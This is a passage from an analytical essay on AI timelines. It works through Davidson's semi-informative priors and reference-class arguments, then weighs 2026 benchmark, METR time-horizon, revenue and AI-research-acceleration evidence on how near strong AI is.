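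Some readers will still distrust the whole discussion. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky describes a skeptic who doesn't trust herself to judge such wild claims, notices that the people making them are few and similar, and wants to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts agree. Karnofsky has felt much of this himself, but he objects that if everyone ignored ideas that lacked a consensus, no idea could ever gain one, even a true one. This is a good reason to keep examining the arguments. But outsiders may still reasonably give the group's estimates less weight, because a few like-minded people can convince each other of a number without good evidence.

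### Sixty-four years without success

Perhaps the most common simple view is that researchers have tried to build AGI for decades and have always failed. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, worked out how much that failure should count. By AGI he meant software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than a human's cost. He imagined someone isolated since 1956, the usual date for the start of AI research. Once a year she hears how much effort has gone into AI and whether AGI exists yet, but nothing about what the systems can do. Davidson asked what probability she should give, in 2021, to AGI being built by a given year.

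He began with a rule Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Someone who knows only that it has risen on each of N days should put the chance of another sunrise at (N + 1)/(N + 2). If each year since 1956 is a trial that could have produced AGI, then after 64 failures the chance of success is 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036.

Davidson rejected this answer because Laplace's rule starts from a 50% chance of success on the first trial. With one-year trials, it implies that someone in 1956 should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, which should make no difference. It is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

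He kept the method but replaced the 50% with a much lower "first-trial probability", which he chose by looking at other technologies. If that probability is 1/N, then after n failures the chance of success on the next trial is

1 / (N + n/v)

where v, the number of "virtual successes", measures how firmly one holds the initial estimate. Davidson mostly sets v to 1, and a lower value would let failures pull the estimate down faster. With N at 300, the chance of success next year is 1/(300 + n), so the chance of failure is (299 + n)/(300 + n). The chance of failure the year after that is (300 + n)/(301 + n), and so on. When these fractions multiply, nearly everything cancels, which leaves

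chance of success within the next m years = m / (299 + n + m)

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036. That gives a probability of 16/379, or 4.2%, which matches Davidson's table. By the end of 2025 there had been 69 failures, so the probability for the next seven years is 7/375, or about 1.9%.

The years without AGI make little difference to an estimate that started low. Someone who in 1956 gave AGI a 1 in 300 chance of arriving each year would not be very surprised by 64 years without it, and her estimate for the next year would fall only to 1 in 364. Davidson compares this to ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. A visitor who first put the daily chance of rain at 1 in 2 should lower it to 1 in 12, while one who started at 1 in 50 should lower it only to 1 in 60.

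People have arguably been trying to automate their work since civilization began, and counting those earlier years of failure lowers the 4.2% to around 3%. Counting every year since 5000 BC equally would lower it to 0.2%, but technology hardly changed in most of those years. The 3% comes from Davidson, who tried weighting the years by population, economic growth or technological progress and found that the whole period before 1956 was equivalent to only about 140 to 220 modern years.

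### Where 1 in 300 comes from

The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 implies that in 1956 there was an even chance of AGI by 2255. The table shows the results for other values. Its third column comes from Davidson, and the last applies the same formula to the seven years after 2025.

| First-trial probability | Years from 1956 for an even chance of AGI | Chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2021 | Chance of AGI in the seven years after 2025 |
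|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 49 | 12% | 5.6% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 8.9% | 4.0% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 4.2% | 1.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 1/3,000 | 2,999 | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Davidson chose 1 in 300 by comparing AGI with four groups of cases, and he calls all the resulting arguments fairly weak. The group he finds most relevant is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he uses a more cautious 25% chance of success within 100 years, which corresponds to 1 in 300. The data on mathematical conjectures are much better, and an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled each year. But he doubts that settling a conjecture is much like building AGI.

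For inventions that transformed work and society, Davidson assumes two past cases and gets an upper limit of about 1 in 130 for the annual probability. Two cases in 10,000 years would give 1 in 5,000 if every year counted equally. His limit is much higher because he assumes such inventions are more likely in years when technology advances faster.

His remaining comparison is with technologies that scientists are trying to build today. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the Forum post that introduced Davidson's work, proposed a similar test, saying the same prior should also work for mind reading, or for medicine that extends lives faster than people age. Davidson supposes that ten such transformative technologies are in progress. If each has a 1 in 300 chance a year, we should expect at most about a third of one per decade, which isn't absurd. At 1 in 100,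 we should expect up to one per decade, which is more than Davidson thinks likely.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, rejects the whole approach as "useless". The commenter sees no sense in speaking of a "first trial" in AI research, let alone in giving it a probability that bears on every later one. Davidson agrees that research is not really a series of identical trials, but he argues that the formula amounts to a probability distribution over how long AGI will take, and that other ways of producing one give similar answers. For example, when he tried a model in which AGI requires several separate achievements, the 4.2% rose to between 5.4% and 6.9%. That model assumes nothing about how many achievements are still missing, so someone with good reason to think that several are missing should use a lower probability.

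### Counting researchers and computation

Far more people and machines worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960, but the calculation so far treats the two years alike. As an alternative, Davidson counts each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done as one trial. If AI research had grown by 4.3% a year, the average for American research as a whole, the chance of AGI by 2036 would have stayed at about 4%. He estimates that AI research grew by about 11% a year, so each year contains more trials, and the chance rises to about 8%.

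He also tried counting each 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest AI system as a trial. Cheaper chips and higher spending add many more trials, and this version raises the estimate to about 15%. Part of the rise comes from giving weight to a much later start date, which removes most of the past failures from the count, on the theory that AGI was out of reach until computers could match the brain.

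As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, Davidson's central estimate of 8% draws on all three ways of defining a trial. He initially gives each 30% of the weight and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI can never exist. He then shifts weight away from any version that had made AGI by 2020 too likely. The result matches the figure from counting researchers alone, but only by coincidence.

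The 8% estimate applied as of 2021. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the chance that it would arrive by 2036 would drop to 4.6%, and by his definition it had not arrived. His central case also assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2036. Faster growth in spending would add trials in future years, but also failed trials in past years.

The higher figures exceed 4% because they already account for the growth of AI research and computation, so anyone who starts from them can't count that growth again as evidence for raising them further.

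### Less than 1% a decade

On the Forum, fergusq proposed a much lower prior, arguing that superintelligence might arrive in any of many decades, so the chance for each decade is very small, "way less than 1%". Superintelligence is more demanding than AGI and deserves a lower prior, but fergusq thought both were remote.

Spreading the probability evenly at 1% per decade would cover 100 decades, or 1,000 years. A figure far below 1% would mean spreading it over many thousands of years, and fergusq didn't explain why the range should be so long. In Davidson's formula, a 0.1% chance over the next decade corresponds to a first-trial probability of about 1 in 10,000. To hold that view, a person in 1956 would have had to think there was an even chance that AGI would take more than 9,900 years. Davidson thinks a first-trial probability below 1 in 3,000 would be hard to justify.

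Fergusq did offer some support, arguing that a young field can advance quickly and still have most of the way to go, much as rapid progress in physics never meant that physics was nearly finished. In 1843 Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, might do. Computing seemed to be moving fast at the time, but the first general-purpose electronic computer, ENIAC, did not appear until 1945. This history is a good reason not to assume that fast progress will continue, but a wait of about 100 years is weak evidence for a wait of thousands.

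Chappell replied that superintelligence is much more likely in a decade that follows extraordinary progress, when a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously, than in a decade picked at random. This is a good reason not to spread the probability evenly across decades. But the argument relies on recent progress, so anyone who uses it to set the prior can't count that progress again as evidence.

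Mathers made a rough calculation without going into how current systems work. He supposed a 25% chance of AGI within 100 years, or 2.5% a decade if spread evenly. He cut that by a factor of five, to 0.5%, in case AGI is less likely in the next decade than in later ones. He admitted that even the 25% might be far too high. So Mathers could reach a prior close to fergusq's, and he still thought 0.5% was worth worrying about.

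### Which past cases count?

Much of this disagreement is about reference classes, the sets of past cases from which people take a base rate. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander gives an example about whether AI would kill everyone. One person says that people have made a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has wiped out humanity, so the base rate is about 0%. Another says that about a dozen times an intelligent species has given rise to a more intelligent one, as *Homo habilis* did to *Homo erectus*, and the newer species has always wiped out the older, so the base rate is about 100%. Estimates of when AI will arrive face the same difficulty.

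LessWrong users call this "reference class tennis". Alexander concludes that base rates are no easier to use here than any other method, because someone still has to argue that one comparison is better than another.

A good comparison has to share whatever makes the outcome likely or unlikely, so neither list in his example is very good. Most of the hundred inventions could never have killed everyone, so their record is weak evidence about one that perhaps could. The other list is about evolution, and *Homo habilis* neither designed *Homo erectus* nor had the chance to stop.

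In arguments about timing, too, someone who already has a date in mind can cite Wilbur Wright's flight to make AGI look close or Babbage's engine to make it look distant. Davidson uses several reference classes and says how much he trusts each, which is better than defending one favourite but doesn't remove the uncertainty. The class he trusts most could support a first-trial probability anywhere from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 50, which gives a chance of AGI by 2036 anywhere from 0.5% to 12%.

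### Is 50-50 the neutral place to start?

Someone who distrusts every comparison might prefer to start at 50%. Alexander recommends this for a statement a person knows nothing about, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic". This applies the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them.

But the answer depends on how one lists the possibilities. Someone guessing the colour of the next car to pass could list the choices as "red" and "not red" and give red 50%. She could do the same for blue and for white, and the three probabilities would add up to 150%. Alexander criticizes a similar mistake in the same essay. If a giant alien starship approached Earth, someone could list a hundred ways the visit might go, only one of them deadly, and conclude that the danger was 1%. That conclusion would follow only if all hundred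 were equally likely.

Byrnes gives 50-50 odds of going from the right idea to AGI within seven years. If those odds rest only on ignorance, someone equally ignorant could give the same odds for 14 years. Both estimates can be right only if there is no chance that AGI takes between seven and 14 years. Giving 50% to seven years amounts to claiming that the median is seven years, and that claim needs support.

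Other ways of dividing the possibilities give other answers. If the path could take anything up to 100 years and every year is equally likely, the chance of finishing within seven is 7%. Someone unsure even of the scale might give equal chances to 1–10 years, 10–100 years and 100–1,000 years. If she also assumes that, within each range, each doubling of the time is equally likely, the chance of finishing within seven years is about 28%. Neither approach is obviously more neutral than the one that gives 50%.

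Byrnes based his 50% partly on ignorance and partly on how far language models had come between 2018 and 2025. That progress shows that AI can change a lot in seven years, but it doesn't show that half of all promising ideas would lead to AGI that quickly. His 50% seems too high as a starting point.

Even if that figure is lowered to 7%, the forecast he was criticizing is still too low. With only a 1 in 10 chance that somebody already has the right idea, the chance of AGI by 2032 would be at least 0.7%, seven times the limit Bouchard set.

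### What each side has to show

The prior determines how much evidence it takes to raise or lower the probability of AGI to a given level. Raising it from 1% to 10% changes the odds from 1:99 to 1:9, which takes a likelihood ratio of 11. Lowering it from the 1.9% in Davidson's simplest calculation to 0.1% takes evidence about 19 times as probable if AGI is not coming as if it is.

The table does the same for several forecasts. The priors for Karnofsky's forecasts are Davidson's central estimates from 2021, and the other priors come from the formula with a first-trial probability of 1 in 300.

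| Forecast | Prior | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: at least 10% by 2036 | 8% | 1.3 to 1 in favour |
| Karnofsky: 50% by 2060 | 13% | 7 to 1 in favour |
| Karnofsky: two-thirds by 2100 | 20% | 8 to 1 in favour |
| Ord: 20% within five years | 1.3% | 18 to 1 in favour |
| An even chance in the seven years after 2025 | 1.9% | 53 to 1 in favour |
| Bouchard: 0.1% in the seven years after 2025 | 1.9% | 19 to 1 against |

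The comparison is rough, because Karnofsky and Ord forecast transformative AI, which could arrive without AGI, and Bouchard used an especially demanding definition of AGI. Karnofsky wrote that Davidson's estimates were lower than his own but "not much lower", and concluded that there was no enormous burden of proof. That is right for 2036, but his figures for 2060 and 2100 need much more support.

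Ord's 20% and Bouchard's claim that AGI almost certainly won't arrive by 2032 need evidence of about the same strength in opposite directions, although Ord's forecast sounds much more daring. From fergusq's prior of 0.1%, however, Bouchard's forecast needs no evidence, and Ord's needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 250 to 1.

A ratio of 19 to 1 against AGI by 2032 is hard to reach, because what people saw in 2025 must have had at most about a 5% chance of happening if AGI were going to arrive by then. The weaknesses of language models may meet that standard for AGI built from language models. They count for less against AGI built some other way, since language models could have had the same weaknesses in 2025 even if another approach was going to succeed by 2032. The 53 to 1 ratio needed for an even chance is harder still to reach, because AI systems could do well on many tests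 even if AGI were decades away.

Several weaker pieces of evidence can together make a strong case, because the likelihood ratios of independent pieces multiply. Two ratios of about 4.4 are enough to reach 19. But ten test scores that rose because of the same improvement in training are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. The same is true of a long list of failures caused by one missing ability.

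## What do current AI systems show about how near strong AI is?

AI systems improved a great deal in 2026, which makes it more likely that strong AI is near. But the largest gains came on tasks where software can check the answer, and the systems still do badly at some of the judgment that research requires. The most relevant evidence comes from inside the AI companies, where the systems already seem to speed up research, but outsiders can't check most of that evidence.

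Strong AI has never been developed, so nobody can measure how probable a given test score or economic figure would be if strong AI were near (say, within about seven years) or distant. Any likelihood ratio for such a result is a rough judgment.

### Puzzles and games that people find easy

In 2025 many skeptics of near-term strong AI cited ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few examples of a coloured grid before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorizing old answers helps very little. When Bouchard cited the test in October 2025, people could solve about 100% of the puzzles and the best AI systems scored under 30%. In 2026 the best systems passed 90%.

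ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzles, has since added ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games. Players get no instructions, so they have to find out what their moves do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. People can solve all of the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

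The scores differ because ARC Prize used two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only its own notes. The Provider Adapter harness preserved Astra's reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long conversations, so Astra could reuse earlier work. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

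Memory had mattered just as much for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), retaining the model's reasoning and compressing long conversations tripled its score. With both settings on, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

The 62.7% score is better for comparing different companies' models. The 99.9% score matters more for judging how near strong AI is, because a company trying to build AGI can give its model whatever memory works best. The higher score would mean little if the harness had contained hints about the games, but the retained reasoning and compression it provided are useful for almost any long task.

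Astra also learned the games quickly. On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median person ARC Prize had tested. This is directly relevant to the demanding definition of AGI, which requires a system to learn from as little experience as a person does. ARC Prize similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. But Astra had trained on an enormous amount of data before it saw its first game, and it has matched people's efficiency only in small, simple environments that leave out most of what makes real situations confusing.

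In an October 2025 post, Bouchard listed tasks he said a language model would fail if anyone tried them, including playing a video game it had never seen and making a new scientific discovery. He said no model had made such a discovery, despite the trillions of words models had produced. Within a year, Astra had mastered simple games that were unfamiliar to it. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving longstanding open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture.

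### Why failing a test counts for more than passing it

A comment on Bouchard's *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* (2025) uses chess to argue that these successes may be weaker evidence than they seem. If computers could not play chess competently, that would be strong evidence against imminent AGI, because an AGI could do anything a person can. But IBM's Deep Blue could play chess very well in 1996, and about 30 years later there was still no AGI.

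Suppose someone thinks the chance that some system would have mastered ARC-AGI-3 by now was 90% if AGI is near and 50% if it is distant. Success then multiplies her odds that AGI is near by 1.8 (90 ÷ 50), whereas failure would have divided them by 5 (50 ÷ 10).

The size of this asymmetry depends on what she expected. A skeptic who was sure that language models could not cope with unfamiliar games might have put the chance of success at 10% if AGI is distant. Success then multiplies his odds that AGI is near by 9. He can avoid this large change by deciding afterwards that the test was easy, but then he has to admit he was wrong about what language models could do.

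Failing a test is also better evidence about the present than about the future. A system that scores under 30% on puzzles nearly everyone can solve isn't AGI, but its score doesn't show that AGI is more than seven years away. On ARC-AGI-2, AI systems had largely overcome this weakness about a year after Bouchard cited it.

People who expect AGI soon complain that skeptics replace each test as soon as a system passes it. In 2025 some of them accused François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, of moving the goalposts when the second set replaced the first. ARC Prize openly replaces its tests, writing that "as frontier AI capabilities advance, our benchmarks must advance with them." But defenders of ARC-AGI-2 did not change the rules after the fact, since they had said when the test was new that even a perfect score would not show that a system was AGI, and that they hoped one would solve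 it within a few years.

When designers replace a test, though, they look for tasks that people find easy and current systems find hard, so scores on the new test start low almost regardless of how far away AGI is. A low score in the first few months therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. How long a test lasts is more informative. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best systems score so highly that the test can no longer separate them. Some of those scores are inflated because test questions have leaked into the data that companies use for training. If designers ever ran out of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, that would be much stronger evidence than any single score.

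Test scores can also usually show which of two systems is better, but not by how much. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts them with degrees Celsius. One more degree is always the same amount of warming, but nobody knows whether going from 30% to 90% on ARC-AGI-2 is a bigger improvement than going from 0% to 30%. Test scores therefore can't settle whether progress is speeding up or stalling.

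Someone who had no firm view of what language models could learn might reasonably double their odds that strong AI is near after seeing the ARC results. Raising Davidson's simplest estimate to an even chance would require multiplying the odds by 53.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can complete, which is easier to interpret than a test score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

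METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs a model on the same tasks. Longer tasks tend to be harder for models, so METR fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. For an 80% chance, t has to fall to h divided by 4^(1/b).

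A model's time horizon can be much shorter at 80% success than at 50%. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. The 12-hour figure means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks like METR's that take a person 12 hours, and an employer would usually want a higher success rate. It does not mean that the model can do half of everything a person does in 12 hours.

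METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post about METR's revised figures, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year. If the 80% horizon also doubles every four months, a model will reach 12 hours at 80% success about 13 months after one first reached 12 hours at 50%.

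The measurements have become less reliable as models have improved. METR warned in 2026 that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It published its next set of results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using far longer tasks and some that were more open-ended.

Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker at judgment than at coding. METR had models design new tests of AI systems, and its staff thought none of them were useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training probably explains much of the gap between coding and judgment. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding, works well when a computer can check the answer, as it can for code and much of mathematics.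 It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

Critics have also questioned the calculation because METR treats the time a task takes people as exact, though it sometimes rests on a few attempts or a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. If METR's human times were all off by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time as well.

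Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested a different assumption, that tasks get steadily harder for AI each time the human time doubles. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons may reflect less improvement than it seemed to. This does not explain the recent growth, because the leading models are now well past 30 minutes.

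Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University, thinks METR's method contains so many errors that its graph should not change anyone's estimate, which means giving it a likelihood ratio of 1. He has reason to object to how people use the graph. As Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes, people who share it online often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. But a ratio of 1 is hard to defend. The errors make it difficult to know whether a model's horizon is 5 hours or 12, but they don't explain why newer models keep completing tasks that older ones could not.

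A better objection is that METR's tasks are not much like real work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) acknowledged that the systems of the time could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant. Naam argues that any test that software can grade will favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones. Inside OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's graph implied. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published figures of the same quality, so he can't show that growth also fell short of the forecasts there.

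METR's graph is weaker evidence that strong AI is near than its steep line suggests, because people who think strong AI is distant could also expect much of what it shows. Even if current systems lack judgment and nobody knows how to supply it, they could still get better every few months at tasks that software can check. Naam's data and METR's results on judgment are stronger evidence about timing, and both suggest that strong AI is further away than the graph alone implies.

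### What has happened to work and revenue

In 2025 Bouchard saw very little sign that AI systems were replacing workers or making them more productive. Perhaps the systems could not really do the work, or perhaps they could and companies were slow to use them.

The best-known evidence for the first explanation is a 2025 METR trial, which randomly assigned experienced programmers' tasks to be done with or without AI tools. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools, although they thought the tools had made them faster. Bouchard also cited a customer-support study with mixed results, in which AI made the most experienced workers less productive.

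The 19% figure is now out of date. The models have improved a great deal since the trial, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) refers to newer data on "how AI accelerates software developers". But the trial is still a good reason not to rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

AI companies' revenue is hard to explain if their systems have no real ability. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. By the time he wrote in 2026, it was growing eightfold a year.

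But revenue measures what customers pay, which may differ from what they gain. A company might buy AI tools because its competitors have them, or because it hopes to find a use for them later. In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, Bouchard claimed that generative AI was of little financial value to businesses. He thinks a better measure would be how much extra profit customers make by using it.

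Fast revenue growth doesn't show that AGI is coming either. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about 300-fold, from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in the spring of 2026. Two more increases of that size would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times world output. The growth has to slow long before then, whether or not anyone builds AGI. The amount of revenue could eventually be better evidence than the growth rate. If companies were spending nearly as much on AI as the world now spends on intellectual work, it would be hard to deny that AI was doing a lot of that work.

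Self-driving cars show why it is hard to tell a lack of ability from slow adoption. In the discussion of Bouchard's October 2025 post, one reader cited crash data published by the driverless-taxi company Waymo as evidence that its cars were safer than human drivers. Bouchard replied that a parked car is also perfectly safe. Waymo's cars drove only in selected areas, with people available to help remotely. He argued that if they could drive as well as people, there would be an enormous commercial opportunity to use them everywhere.

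Bouchard is right that doing a job under selected conditions is easier than doing it everywhere people do it. But he ruled out slow adoption too quickly. Even if self-driving cars could drive anywhere, a company would need years to build enough of them and get permission to use them in each city.

Poor reliability can also limit a useful system's impact. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a robotics model from Google DeepMind sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. The model can clearly do real factory work, but it fails about once in every 25 attempts, and someone has to notice and correct the mistakes.

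Small economic effects so far are only weak evidence against AGI by 2032. Suppose the chance of seeing only small effects by now is 80% if AGI will arrive by 2032 and 95% if it won't. Seeing them would then reduce the odds by only about a sixth. They are much stronger evidence against AGI in 2027, because systems that close to matching people should already be doing a large share of people's work.

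AI companies are a good place to test whether limited ability or slow adoption is the main problem. They get the newest models before anyone else, and their staff know how to use them. If the models can't speed up work there, slow adoption is a poor explanation.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Sarma and colleagues consider how much AI speeds up AI research to be the most relevant leading indicator of rapid progress. Faster research produces better AI, which may speed up research again. But this process won't necessarily keep accelerating. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, researchers may need to work twice as fast just to maintain the old rate of progress.

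AI companies often report how much of their code AI writes. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI wrote 90% of the company's code, but when pressed he said this was true of many teams, not all, according to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*. Even an accurate figure would be a poor measure of how much of the research AI does, because researchers also have to decide what to try, wait for experiments to run and interpret the results.

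In September 2026 Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its own progress. But two months later, METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR's staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing researchers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true rate could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one.

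The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was.

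METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae, Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants, though METR saw signs that the models would soon do more work on their own.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers. In a review of Anthropic's risk report in May, METR (2026) had been just as critical of an earlier staff survey, objecting to its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

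Even if staff did work 12 times faster on some tasks, the company as a whole would not speed up as much. Thomas Kwa, one of the METR researchers who introduced the time horizon, makes this point about code. Suppose programming takes half of a project's time and AI makes it 12 times faster. The other half takes as long as before, so the whole project goes about 1.85 times as fast. Even if programming took no time, the project would go only twice as fast. Researchers may do somewhat better than this by changing how they work, for example by testing many more ideas in code. Some of Kwa's colleagues also disagree with his assumptions.

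Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other companies go faster. METR took no payment from Anthropic, so fergusq's complaint about companies with something to sell applies less to METR's conclusions than to Anthropic's own statements. But METR depended on data Anthropic supplied, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret some of it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

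In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi interprets METR's findings as a sign that, if the trend continues, AI may be less than a year from improving itself without human help. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

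The result also has less dramatic interpretations. A very good programming tool could double the speed of progress on well-specified tasks without being close to AGI. As Infobae notes, Anthropic's index covers work that is easy to check, so METR's estimate may overstate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look better. The acceleration is much harder to see without Anthropic's unreleased models. thezvi grants that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at the model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

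If the twofold speed-up is real and AI caused most of it, it might be about three times as probable if strong AI is near as if it is distant. If the true figure is 1.1, the speed-up is hardly evidence that strong AI is near. The speed-up also overlaps with the other evidence, because the index is made up of benchmark scores. Anyone who has already counted the better scores and longer time horizons should count only what METR's assessment adds, which is mainly evidence that AI is causing the speed-up.

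Suppose someone gives all the test results together a likelihood ratio of 2 and the evidence from AI research a ratio of 3. The combined ratio of 6 would raise Davidson's simplest estimate of AGI within seven years from 1.9% to about 10%, and fergusq's prior from 0.1% to only 0.6%. To think AGI by then more likely than not, that person would need a much higher prior or have to find the evidence far more convincing.

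### Are some abilities still missing?

Someone can accept all of these gains and still think AGI is distant. Current systems may lack abilities that more training of the same kind won't give them, such as learning from a few examples, continuing to learn after training ends, or handling situations unlike anything in their training data. If any of these is necessary for AGI and out of reach for language models, AGI will need a new approach.

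Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, holds part of this view. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* cites his claims that the age of scaling, in which companies improved AI mainly by training larger models, has ended and that neural networks still generalize inadequately. The post also quotes a calculation by Toby Ord about Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips. Ord estimated that matching the improvement between two generations of GPT models through reinforcement learning alone would take about a million times as much total training computation.

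One reply is that AI can do human work without learning the way people do. A commenter on Bouchard's October 2025 post argued that AI is so much faster and cheaper than a person that it can often succeed by brute force. For example, it could reread every mathematics paper and look for results that nobody had combined. Bouchard answered that mathematicians were still doing the combining and using language models only as a search tool. But he said he would count it as a new idea if a model could read the literature and come up with new proofs by itself. If GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture with little human help, it has met that condition.

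The results on ARC-AGI-3 also make it harder to claim that language models can't learn something unfamiliar from a little experience. Astra's harness let it keep what it had worked out during a game, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a model can keep learning over many months in a job, as a person does.

The tests METR relies on have not shown the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted would come in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. In November 2026, METR reported seeing no sign of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during its work at Anthropic.

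Poor judgment on open-ended tasks is now a better argument than ARC-AGI-2 scores that AI systems lack some ability. It also affects how soon researchers could find a new approach, if AGI needs one. AI already helps them write code and run experiments, which should let them test ideas faster. But METR's staff found nothing useful among the tests that models designed, which suggests that AI can't yet help much in deciding what is worth testing. If a model designed a test that METR's researchers wanted to use, that would be better evidence that strong AI is near than another doubling of the time horizon.

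## How far can experts and forecasters be relied on?

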